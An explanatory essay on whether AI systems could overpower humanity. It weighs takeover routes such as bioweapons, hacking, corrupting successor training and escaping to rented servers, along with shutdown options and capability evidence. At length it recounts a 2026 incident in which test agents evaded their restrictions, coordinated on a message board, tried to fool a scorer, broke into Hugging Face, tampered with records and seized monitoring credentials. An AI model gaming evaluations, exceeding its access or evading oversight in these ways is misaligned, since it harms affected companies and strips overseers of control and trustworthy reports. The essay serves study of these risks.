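Karnofsky agrees with the sceptics about some of the best-known routes to takeover. He told 80,000 Hours that a bioweapon would be "one of the worst strategies" for an AI that wanted power, unless the weapon did far more harm than any pandemic in history. The attack would not put the AI in charge of anything, and it would make everyone as angry and alert as possible while they could still slow AI development or switch the AI off. Even if they did neither, they would trust AI with less.

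He thinks an AI would do better to interfere with the training of other AIs. An AI that expects a newer model to replace it cannot wait forever, so it might try to make its successors loyal to it, as quietly as possible and with a plausible excuse for anything people noticed. None of RAND's three scenarios is like this, because nobody would die until much later, if at all.

Karnofsky still considers pandemics one of the most serious dangers of misuse. Bioweapons have never caused a global catastrophe, but natural pandemics have been deadlier than any other kind of disaster, and it is hard to see what would stop a well-made artificial one. He worries that the sort of person who now carries out a random bombing or a school shooting might one day have an expert's help. Such a person might not care that the attack would bring them no power. Karnofsky and Vermeer both favour better preparation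 for pandemics, including stocks of very effective masks and better surveillance for new diseases, which would help no matter who or what caused an outbreak.

He is more dismissive of cyberattacks on power stations and waterworks. With analysts at GovAI, a research group, he looked for past cases and found that hackers had done very little damage, much less than people with guns. Operators generally restart the equipment by hand within a few hours. Even Russia's cyberattacks on Ukraine struck him as "pretty underwhelming" for a state at war. Defenders also have options that they rarely use because of the inconvenience, such as taking more equipment offline and requiring more checks before a payment goes through. He pointed out that the world worked more like this in 1990 and was not a terrible place.

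AI hacking has become a much more urgent subject since Karnofsky said this in July 2025. In September 2026, Gulf News reported Amodei's warning that within months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause billions of dollars of damage. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security company SentinelOne who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, said that doomsday arguments in general "don't really hold water" and that AI companies like them partly because they help with recruitment.

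Better AI hackers do not refute Karnofsky's main point, which was about how much harm hacking does. Billions of dollars of damage would be a disaster for many businesses but would leave humanity in charge. However, hacking could also help an AI take over without causing visible damage, if the AI broke into a data centre to run unmonitored copies of itself or to alter the training of the next model. Past cyberattacks are not much of a guide to this risk, because human hackers could not copy themselves.

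### Evidence that would change minds

RAND's four requirements suggest a practical test of the sceptics' view. If robots and AIs kept a large data centre and its power supply running for a year without people on site or human repairs, the argument that AI cannot survive without us would be much weaker. Xing would have reason to reconsider if AI-run laboratories began to complete difficult but harmless biology projects with few failures and little human help.

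Narayanan and Kapoor made a testable prediction that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. The experiment in which an AI raised about three times as much for charity as professional canvassers did is slight evidence against their view, but the participants gave up only pennies, and for a good cause. The evidence would be much stronger if AIs regularly persuaded employees to break security rules that human con artists could not get them to break, or if governments and companies gave AIs final authority over power grids or weapons within a few years.

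People who expect AI to defeat humanity should worry less if AI keeps getting better for several years at research that can be done on a computer, while weapons, robots and medicines improve no faster than before. That would suggest physical experiments and manufacturing limit progress even when there are a very large number of AI researchers. It would be weaker evidence if AI still could not do research as well as a good human team during those years, since Karnofsky does not expect AIs to be able to take over until they can.

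## Could people shut the AIs down or turn other AIs against them?

If AIs depend on human workers, those workers could switch them off. Karnofsky considered this objection in 2022, along with two others he often heard, that rival AIs would keep one another in check and that people would see a takeover coming in time to stop it.

### Unplugging the servers

Advanced AI mostly runs in large buildings that depend on the power grid, so the authorities can find them and cut their power. On Cold Takes, Karnofsky accepts that this would hinder hostile AIs. He writes that if everyone realised what the AIs were planning, people could drastically reduce the number of AIs by attacking or shutting down the few areas that hold most of the servers.

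On his account, people can shut the AIs down only if they act early, so the AIs try to set up their headquarters before anyone realises. A headquarters might acquire enough weapons and human allies that governments would hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many fairly small countries today. People might know that the AIs there were gathering resources and behaving unethically, and still disagree about how serious the threat was. The AIs could also bargain with a government for protection, or split up among many sites and hide on other people's hardware.

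However, the hardware AIs need limits how well they could hide. Even the chips OpenAI used to serve its customers in 2025 could have run only about 1.2 million of Karnofsky's copies. An AI that fled to rented servers and hijacked office computers might survive, but it would probably lose most of its copies.

METR (2026), a research organisation that tests what AI agents can do, concluded in a June progress report that agents working inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents that run without human knowledge or permission. But it judged that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it going if the company made shutting it down a high priority. METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

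### If a rogue AI had already spread

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for RAND, Vermeer (2025) asks what the United States could do about an AI that could not simply be shut down. He assumes that the AI has spread around the world, or soon will, and poses an imminent and catastrophic danger. He considers only measures with global reach that the country could take alone and at short notice. He leaves out cutting the power to particular data centres, dividing up networks, and trying to deter or persuade the AI, although he thinks such measures are probably critical to any overall strategy.

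The most drastic of his three options is a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse. The United States would explode nuclear warheads in space, each sending out a pulse that could damage electronics on the ground. One warhead would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 warheads, with pauses between explosions while the atmosphere recovered.

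Nobody knows how many computers would fail. A windowless, metal-clad building weakens the pulse about tenfold, and large data centres may be among the better-shielded buildings. The pulse might do more damage to the power grid, which could cut off the AI's electricity but would also cut off electricity to the people fighting it. Other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for the start of a war and retaliate. Vermeer concludes that the pulse may not be viable.

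People could try to stop the AI from copying itself and coordinating its copies by shutting down the Internet. But the Internet has no central switch, and most of the large operators that direct its traffic are probably outside the United States. It would be somewhat more practical to target the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. That system relies on 13 root servers run by 12 organisations, nine of which have headquarters in the United States. If the servers were shut down, however, stored copies of the addresses would keep most lookups working for about a day, and a capable AI could use the numerical addresses directly.

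Physically disconnecting the Internet would be harder still. It has more than 1,000 exchange points, where networks meet, and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables, as well as satellites and private lines. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI. People would still have to remove it from every machine it already occupied, and coordinate that work without the Internet. Meanwhile, disruption would spread through finance, public safety and industrial control systems.

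Vermeer's third option is to use other AI against the rogue one. "Digital vermin" would spread from machine to machine and use up the computing power the rogue AI needed, while "hunter/killer AI" would find it and delete it. He thinks these tools are more likely to work than the other options, but calls them highly speculative. A hunter/killer AI might lose to the rogue AI if people controlled it tightly, but might go rogue itself if they let it act freely. The hunter's main advantage would be that people could give it whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to steal computing power wherever it could.

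The paper concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable or effective against an AI that has spread worldwide, and that two of the three options would do enormous damage to the people they are meant to protect. Vermeer recommends preventing such a crisis and planning with other countries beforehand so that many governments could act locally at the same time.

This result is evidence against relying on a worldwide emergency switch. It is weaker evidence against unplugging the servers, which is what most people have in mind, because Vermeer excludes that measure and starts with an AI that has already escaped. If most of a hostile AI's copies were still in a few hundred large data centres, cooperating governments could do a great deal to stop it by cutting the power.

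*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates incidents in which regaining control would be "extremely costly" from those in which it would be "impossible". A government can prepare to accept terrible losses in regaining control, but if no response would work, it has to invest beforehand in restricting what an AI could attack.

### Working out who is attacking

Officials would have to agree on what was happening before anyone shut anything down. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise called Robot Insurgency. Participants acted as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, which brings together the president's most senior security advisers, and had to recommend a response to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. In the scenario, the AI controlled robots, drones and systems that run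 water and power supplies.

The main obstacle was working out who was responsible for the attack. Participants wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists, a rogue AI or someone else. A threat of retaliation may deter a government but not an AI, and retaliating against China for an attack it had not made could start a war. An AI that wanted to delay its own shutdown would therefore have much to gain by making its attack look like a foreign state's.

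Many participants also thought that if a rogue AI was responsible, an effective response might be nearly impossible because the AI had already spread so widely. They asked for faster ways to analyse AI and cyberattacks, sturdier infrastructure and a detailed plan made in advance. Their pessimism is weak evidence that an AI could spread that far, since that was a premise of the scenario. Their disagreement about how to respond is more informative, because real officials would face the same choice.

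A real case soon showed that attribution can be slow. In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, found AI agents breaking into its systems. It described an autonomous attacker in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, but could not name the model behind it. On 20 July, nine days after the break-in began, OpenAI determined that its own agents were probably responsible. Both companies had strong reasons to find out quickly, and neither needed to be certain enough to justify a war.

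### Would rival AIs balance one another?

A hostile AI would also have to contend with the AIs of other companies and governments. Karnofsky considers this a reasonable objection to many horror stories about AI. His 2022 reply assumed that AIs would side with one another, but by 2025 he listed coordination as one of their main obstacles. The objection now depends on whether they would cooperate.

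Shared training is one reason to expect that they might. Copies of a single model start with the same numbers inside them, and so with the same dispositions. Human conspiracies tend to leak because each new member might go to the authorities. If 1,200 people each had an independent 1% chance of doing so, the chance that nobody would is

0.99^1,200 ≈ 0.000006

or about one in 170,000. But copies of one model do not decide independently. If one copy would keep the secret in a given situation, most of the others probably would too, so a conspiracy of 1,200 copies might be little more likely to leak than a conspiracy of ten.

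AIs from different companies might also have similar goals, because their developers train them on much the same text and similar practice tasks. Even AIs with nothing else in common might all want more computing power, or want to prevent people from switching them off. They could agree to divide what they gained from a takeover. But the agreement would be hard to enforce, because no court would uphold it and the strongest AI could break it as soon as humans were out of the way.

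Weaker AIs have a reason to side with people. An AI that expected a rival to dominate after a takeover might do better under human rule, especially if people offered it a reward for reporting the plot. Different developers can also use their AIs to monitor one another's. An AI about to become obsolete may see its successor as a competitor with different goals, which is why Karnofsky expects it to try to interfere with the training of new models.

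People would need only enough loyal AIs, with enough computing power, to find and stop the rest. So it matters how readily AIs join forces when nobody has asked them to, and the attack on Hugging Face is the best evidence of that so far.

### Cooperation in the Hugging Face incident

In early July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether AI can find and exploit security flaws by itself. Each agent was meant to work alone and without internet access. Many got around both restrictions, and on 8 July one set up a message board that the others could read.

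Two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing what followed. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents on the board exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

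Most of these agents were stuck. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the test included 198 tasks, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. The agents soon worked out how to produce the right answers by cheating. But they believed the automatic scorer would also check their methods, so they looked for a way to fool it.

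METR believes the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and less to steal answers. But they were mistaken about the scorer. OpenAI's version of the test never checked how an agent had found its answer, so the attack did not raise their scores.

The agents cooperated in surprisingly elaborate ways. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and nine of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random had done work that originated with it. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks, so that the others could learn from the results. Recruiters looked for agents with little left to lose and pressed them to volunteer.

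Of 533 agents that were active on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined it. METR found that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but thought it would be useful to the group and were generally inclined to help their "peers". OpenAI believes this behaviour began when it trained models to work in teams, and that the models then applied the habit where nobody wanted it.

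This incident counts against the hope that AIs would find it hard to organise. Nobody designed the group or chose its leaders, and it formed within hours. But conditions were close to ideal for cooperation. Roughly 95% of the agents were copies of a single research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model. They all had the same goal, and one agent's success in fooling the scorer did not hurt the others. The incident is strong evidence about copies of one model, but almost no evidence about whether AIs from rival companies would trust each other with the future of the world.

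The group was not fully united either. Some agents got in each other's way and ignored requests to pause. OpenAI quotes others that read the board, judged the activity unethical and left. A few took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. But one agent that had hesitated to run unauthorised code did so after another agent told it to and gave it a six-minute deadline. OpenAI is now trying to train its models to distrust unauthorised instructions, which would make this kind of recruitment harder.

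The agents were trying to pass a test, and there is no sign that they wanted to overthrow anyone. In his summary of the findings, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) writes that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, even though they put great effort into tampering with the records of their actions. One of the worst examples he found was an agent that gave a misleading description of a malicious code change. Agents with a larger aim might have been more careful, or might have found it harder to recruit others.

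### How people found and stopped the agents

Other AIs helped people catch them. Hugging Face first noticed the intrusion through a detection system that uses language models to separate real threats from routine noise. It then had AI agents go through more than 17,000 recorded events, which took hours rather than the usual days. The company first tried leading commercial models for this work, but their safety rules blocked it because the rules did not distinguish defenders from attackers. It switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download and run.

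An AI from one maker helped people understand an attack by another maker's AI, as defenders of a balance of power would hope. But this was a modest test, because GLM-5.2 only had to analyse records after the attack, and the attackers had not tried to win it over.

The investigators at OpenAI had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, because they could not have read more than a thousand very long transcripts in six days. METR says the model often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying, and in one case failed to make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. The investigators did not catch it lying, but they could not rule out that it had. If people have to use closely related models to investigate a hostile AI, those models will be a less reliable check on it than one would expect from the number of AIs on each side.

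Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July. By then the agents had run their own code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The company found no tampering with the public models and datasets that its customers use.

The agents then turned back to OpenAI's own systems. By 19 July they had administrator access to part of its cloud infrastructure and had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. That day, another model found access that earlier agents had left behind and used it to make itself an administrator. An alert about unusual activity led OpenAI to start ending the test runs.

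OpenAI shut the agents down easily because they were running in its own tests. But by then the agents had gained a good deal of control over the systems around them, and they had done this while trying to pass an exam. An AI trying to avoid shutdown would have had an obvious use for the credentials to a monitoring tool.

### Would people see it coming?

Hostile AIs would probably make mistakes before they were strong enough to win, and people could then tighten security or stop building them. Karnofsky expects some warning signs but doubts that they would be enough for people to stop a takeover. He compares a takeover to a revolution, which can break out very quickly despite warning signs. In his scenario, AIs cause trouble in scattered incidents, and people keep using them.

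A simple calculation shows why the change could be so abrupt. Suppose an AI values its present position at 4, a successful takeover at 10 and a failed one at 0. It does better by attacking only if

chance of success × 10 > 4

which means a chance above 40%. At 39% it would behave just as a loyal AI would. The values are invented, but any AI that reasoned this way would have some such threshold. In a group, each AI's chance of success also rises as others join, so a few early attackers could bring in many more.

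Something like this happened on the message board. Most agents there were working on other ways to cheat until one of them found a way into Hugging Face's systems. After a second agent confirmed that it worked, hundreds stopped what they were doing and joined in.

Other details of the incident give more support to the optimists. Karnofsky's patient AI behaves well until it can no longer lose, whereas the agents at OpenAI caused an outage, attacked a well-known company and wrote down their reasoning where researchers could later read it. OpenAI found that its current system for monitoring such reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. However, it had improved that system with hindsight, and it had not been running any such monitoring on these tests.

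People had also had other warnings, which OpenAI and Axios describe:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent left a note asking other agents for a missing file |
| 26 May | An agent reached the Internet without permission |
| Late May | An internal team noticed agents using a message board and going online |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, and on-call staff decided not to stop the test |
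| 4–5 July | Heavy activity by agents caused an outage, and OpenAI opened a security incident |
| 8 July | Tests had resumed after repairs, and agents set up a new message board |

About six weeks passed between the late-May observations and the attack on Hugging Face. The people who dealt with the outage in July did not know about the message board or understand its significance. Their repairs happened to erase it, and agents had a new one almost as soon as testing restarted.

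None of the early signs was an attempt to defeat humanity or looked like one. A note asking for a missing file, for example, is easy to dismiss. To act on such a warning, someone has to connect it with other warnings and have the authority to stop valuable work. A company busy with thousands of tests may be worse at this than a government watching for a revolution.

### What the 2026 warnings led to

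OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" and responded much more strongly than Karnofsky's scenario would suggest. It locked away the research model mainly responsible, and it paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, on the latest models it intended to release. It delayed the release of its next major model, Astra, and moved staff to security and safety work. The company now requires monitoring of the model's reasoning whenever it trains or tests a model that has access to tools and is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. After a severe alert, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

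In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had also hacked real systems during testing. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), Anthropic announced that it had halted external tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

OpenAI's pause in training for release lasted two weeks. The company restarted its largest planned training run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026), and AFP reported that selected customers began to receive Astra on 3 September. On 20 September, an agent in training got past the restrictions on its Internet access and asked an outside chatbot questions. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, testing and use of tools for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported. The Associated Press linked this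 pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites.

Later that month, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

These decisions were expensive for companies in fierce competition, and they are evidence that some people would react to warnings. Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra is the most encouraging of them, because OpenAI gave up a release over a problem it had found in its own tests. The training pauses are less reassuring, because the companies chose when to begin and end them, and one of OpenAI's agents had evaded its restrictions again within about three weeks of the largest run restarting.

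In all of these cases, people were responding to AIs that misbehaved openly. Developers are now training their models not to misbehave, and if open misbehavior becomes rarer, people will have fewer incidents to learn from. The training may have made the models trustworthy, or it may have taught some of them to behave well whenever they might be caught. For a time, people would be unable to tell which from the models' behavior.

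## How far present systems have the abilities that defeat would take

An AI that behaves well only while it might be caught is dangerous only if it can do serious harm once nobody is watching. The arguments so far rely on five abilities:

- Long autonomous work. A takeover would probably take months, with no helpful person to correct the AI's mistakes.
- Research. Karnofsky thinks that if AIs won, it would be by inventing better technology than people have.
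- Hacking. AIs could use it to obtain computers or interfere with the training of their successors.
- Survival outside the developer's control. An AI that escaped would need somewhere to run and a way to pay for it.
- Biology. Engineered disease is one of the routes to extinction that RAND could not rule out.

Persuasion would help too, and AI is already more persuasive than champion debaters in short text conversations. But Sienicki and Sienicki warn that evidence for one step towards catastrophe does not automatically support the others. For example, an AI could be excellent at programming and still be unable to keep itself running for a week after someone tried to remove it.

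### Long tasks

The best-known measure of what an AI can do alone is METR's time horizon. METR gives AI agents a large set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and pays skilled people to do most of them. It fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from how long a task takes a person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the human working time at which the curve predicts that the agent will succeed half the time. This measures how difficult the work is, not how long the agent spends on it, and agents that succeed are usually several times faster than people.

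In January, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models with an enlarged set of 228 tasks. The first four rows of the table come from those estimates. The final row is a later measurement, which Lee (2026) discusses in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*.

| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (early 2025) | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
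| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (late 2025) | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

The horizon has doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days among models released since 2024. These figures depend partly on the choice of tasks. With METR's older set of tasks, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days.

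The intervals are so wide because putting an upper limit on an AI's ability requires tasks that are too hard for it, and by early 2026 METR had few tasks that the best models failed. Only 31 of its tasks would take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on just five of these, and the times for the rest were estimates. When METR tested Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026, the result was at least 16 hours, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

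METR introduced harder tasks that November in an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the update found that models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they could finish was doubling every 3.6 months. If that continued, it would reach a working year in about 20 months.

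Half the time is not good enough for a plan that has to stay secret. When METR first measured Claude Opus 4.5, its 50% horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes, but its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported. METR's curve has roughly the form

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^k)

where t is the length of the task and H is the 50% horizon. The two measurements for Opus 4.5 give a k of about 0.6. If the curve held at much higher reliability, the model's 99% horizon would be about seven seconds. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because it would need many more very short tasks to measure them, so this figure is only an extrapolation. But it shows how far a model can be from dependable when it sometimes completes five-hour jobs. METR expects horizons at high reliability to grow about as fast as the others.

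The tasks are also easier than real work in ways that matter for a takeover. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin points out that they involve no other agents to cooperate or compete with, and that mistakes have serious consequences in very few of them. He also argues that METR's sample of human testers is too small and too biased to support its results, and concludes that the graph provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace workers or threaten lives. That conclusion goes too far, because a model that can do a day's debugging is more capable than one that can do only three minutes' worth, even if neither figure is exact. His point about opponents is more serious, because a hostile AI would face people trying to stop it, and one error could expose it.

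### Research on real projects

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) reports on work that the company's researchers gave to AI agents. It estimates that the agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Success depended heavily on the kind of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

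In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam uses such figures to argue that forecasters have greatly overestimated AI. He calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Extrapolations from METR's tests would predict tasks 33 times as long at OpenAI, and he finds that the gap is growing.

Part of this gap arises because METR times people who are new to a project. Naam mentions an estimate that someone who knew the field could be up to ten times as fast. At ten times, the gap at OpenAI would shrink to about threefold. Researchers may also give agents harder tasks as the agents improve, which would hold down the measured success rate. Still, AI would have to speed up research on real projects, so Naam's figures are better evidence about present abilities than a time horizon of a working week.

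METR has also compared agents with people by cost. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test based on a public contest to train a small language model fastest. Over about two years, volunteers had cut the training time from 45 minutes to under two. METR estimated, very roughly, that each further 1% improvement cost about $2,500 in human work. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run to improve on an already excellent entry. GPT-5.5 improved it by about 1% and Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%, while the older GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress. By METR's estimate, $10,000 of human work would have improved it by about 4%.

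Agents do even worse when they have to decide what is worth finding out. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished machine learning papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Two papers are a tiny sample, but METR's November update found a similar weakness. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

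Developers can train a model on millions of problems in mathematics or programming because a computer can quickly check the answers. Checking whether a research question was worth asking takes longer, so Epoch AI warns that the recent acceleration in AI may not extend to work that is hard to verify.

AI systems now get very strong results on problems whose answers can be checked. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #196*, a newsletter from late November 2026, reports that Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann Hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, posed in 1859. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, and Anthropic has since shortened it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Such a proof is strong evidence of reasoning ability, provided the formal statement matches the hypothesis as mathematicians understand it. But the problem had already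 been posed, and an AI designing new weapons would have to choose its own questions and test the answers on physical objects.

According to the Russian report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI's specialists credit humans with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, although one said that an agent had suggested important ones. Another thought he was still better than AI at judging which ideas deserved attention, but was not at all sure that this would last.

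### Is AI speeding up its own development?

An AI with poor research judgment could still speed up AI development by doing the engineering. This speedup is the first stage of the feedback loop that could lead to an intelligence explosion, and researchers began to measure it inside AI companies in 2026.

Anthropic publishes an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads". The share was 26% in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and people supervised the work. A company could hand over a quarter of its research to AI without progressing faster, if the remaining work limited the pace. In its August risk report, Anthropic said it did not believe its models had sped up research enough to fit two years of progress into one.

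METR then spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. METR's November report concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). Since October 2025, their scores on Anthropic's capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Three unreleased models contributed to this result. METR's overall estimate, which allows for more kinds of error, is 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace.

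METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration in Anthropic's progress to AI. If the contributions simply add up, Anthropic would have progressed at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help, and AI raised that to about twice the old pace. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it had lasted, according to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI).

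If METR is right about training compute, research on software must have accelerated by more than the headline figure. Training compute grows roughly 4.5-fold a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that better algorithms and improvements after the main training each multiply that gain by three, which brings the total to about 40-fold a year, or about 1,640-fold over two ordinary years. To achieve the two-year gain in one year with the usual growth in compute, a company would need software gains of about 360-fold instead of the usual ninefold, equivalent to 2.7 years of software progress. This assumes that capability scores rise steadily with the logarithm of the combined gain and that Anthropic's earlier progress matched the industry estimates.

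In a survey at OpenAI, the median researcher said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep their coding agents for three months. If a team's output is proportional to its size, this implies that they thought agents made each person at least two thirds more productive. But the question was hypothetical, and people are poor judges of their own speed. Anthropic employees using the company's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, but METR treated this as very weak evidence.

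The exact size of the acceleration is open to doubt. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's own concerns that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration. If they are right, AI contributed less to it than METR thinks.

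Outsiders cannot easily settle this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. This concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgment. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR takes no payment for its work, although AI companies give it access to their models. McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions and said AI was speeding up research, though by how much was hard to determine.

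The finding matters because Anthropic had promised stronger security and monitoring by the time AI let it make two years of progress in one. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, thought the company appeared to have already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports her remark and adds that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

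Nobody knows whether the loop will keep accelerating. METR saw no evidence of a major obstacle in the next 12 months, but it was not confident in this conclusion and had changed its mind about the possible obstacles several times during the study. In September 2026, more than 20 researchers, among them Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark, published a paper on a possible intelligence explosion. They wrote that some tentative extrapolations suggested that by mid-2028 AI could automate research projects lasting months.

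Karnofsky considers it about as likely as not that, once AIs match human researchers, several years of progress will happen in six to 12 months. A doubling of pace is much less than that, but it seems to have come before AIs match human researchers. Anthropic's researchers still use AI mainly as an assistant, so its poor judgment has not prevented a large effect, though it may limit further gains.

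### Breaking into networks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether AI can carry out a long cyberattack from beginning to end. One of its tests simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network. The strongest model initially completed all 32 steps in three of ten runs. In a later test, six of ten runs succeeded.

With so few runs, the difference could be luck. The results are consistent with a true success rate from 7% to 65% in the first case and from 26% to 88% in the second. Completing the attack at all is more informative than the improvement, because an agent has to be very reliable to get through 32 steps. If every step were equally hard and any failure ended the attempt, a 30% chance of finishing would require 96% success at each step, and a 60% chance would require more than 98%.

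AISI cautions that these results do not show that AI could do the same to a well-defended real network, where people would be watching for intruders and could respond. The attack on Hugging Face shows that AI agents can break into at least some real companies, but it is weaker evidence that they could stay hidden from a prepared defender.

In early December 2026, three American agencies issued a joint statement on recent advances in cryptography and cybersecurity, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #197*. The US government and companies including Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI urged a rapid move to encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. Mowshowitz was still waiting for more clarity, but he took the news as a warning that AI would gain abilities nobody had planned for. If AI could break the encryption that banks and governments rely on, tests on simulated company networks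 would understate what it could do.

### Surviving outside the developer's control

AISI has also tested abilities an AI would need to copy itself and keep the copies running, such as obtaining money and computing power. The best models' success rate rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years. But AISI ran the tests under simplified conditions and does not think models would be likely to succeed at the whole process in the real world.

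An average over separate tasks can hide the most important failure. Suppose an AI could copy its files and rent a server every time, but always lost access when someone checked the account. It would pass two of the three tests, or 67%, but never stay running for long. A convincing demonstration would require one AI to complete every step in sequence, then keep running while a capable team tried to remove it.

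Even an AI that passed would need a lot of hardware to run many copies. METR judged in June that agents could not have hidden a large rogue deployment from an active investigation. A small deployment could still be dangerous if it had access to the training of a new model.

### Biology in the laboratory

The best direct evidence about biology comes from a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks relevant to making a virus. Some could use AI, and the others could use only ordinary Internet resources. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it.

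These percentages represent four successes among the 77 people in the AI group and five among the 76 in the other group, so one more success in the AI group would have almost removed the difference. By a standard calculation, the result is consistent with AI nearly tripling a novice's chance of success or cutting it by more than three quarters. The firmer finding is that more than nine in ten novices failed even with AI's help. This supports Xing's argument that good instructions do not replace practical skill.

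The trial used models from mid-2025, however, and later ones may be much better at spotting what has gone wrong in an experiment. It also tested beginners, whereas a misaligned AI would probably look for trained scientists or an automated laboratory. One expert could be enough for it to succeed, even if many novices had failed. The result is therefore more reassuring about misuse by amateurs than about a hostile AI with skilled helpers, whether or not they knew what they were helping with.

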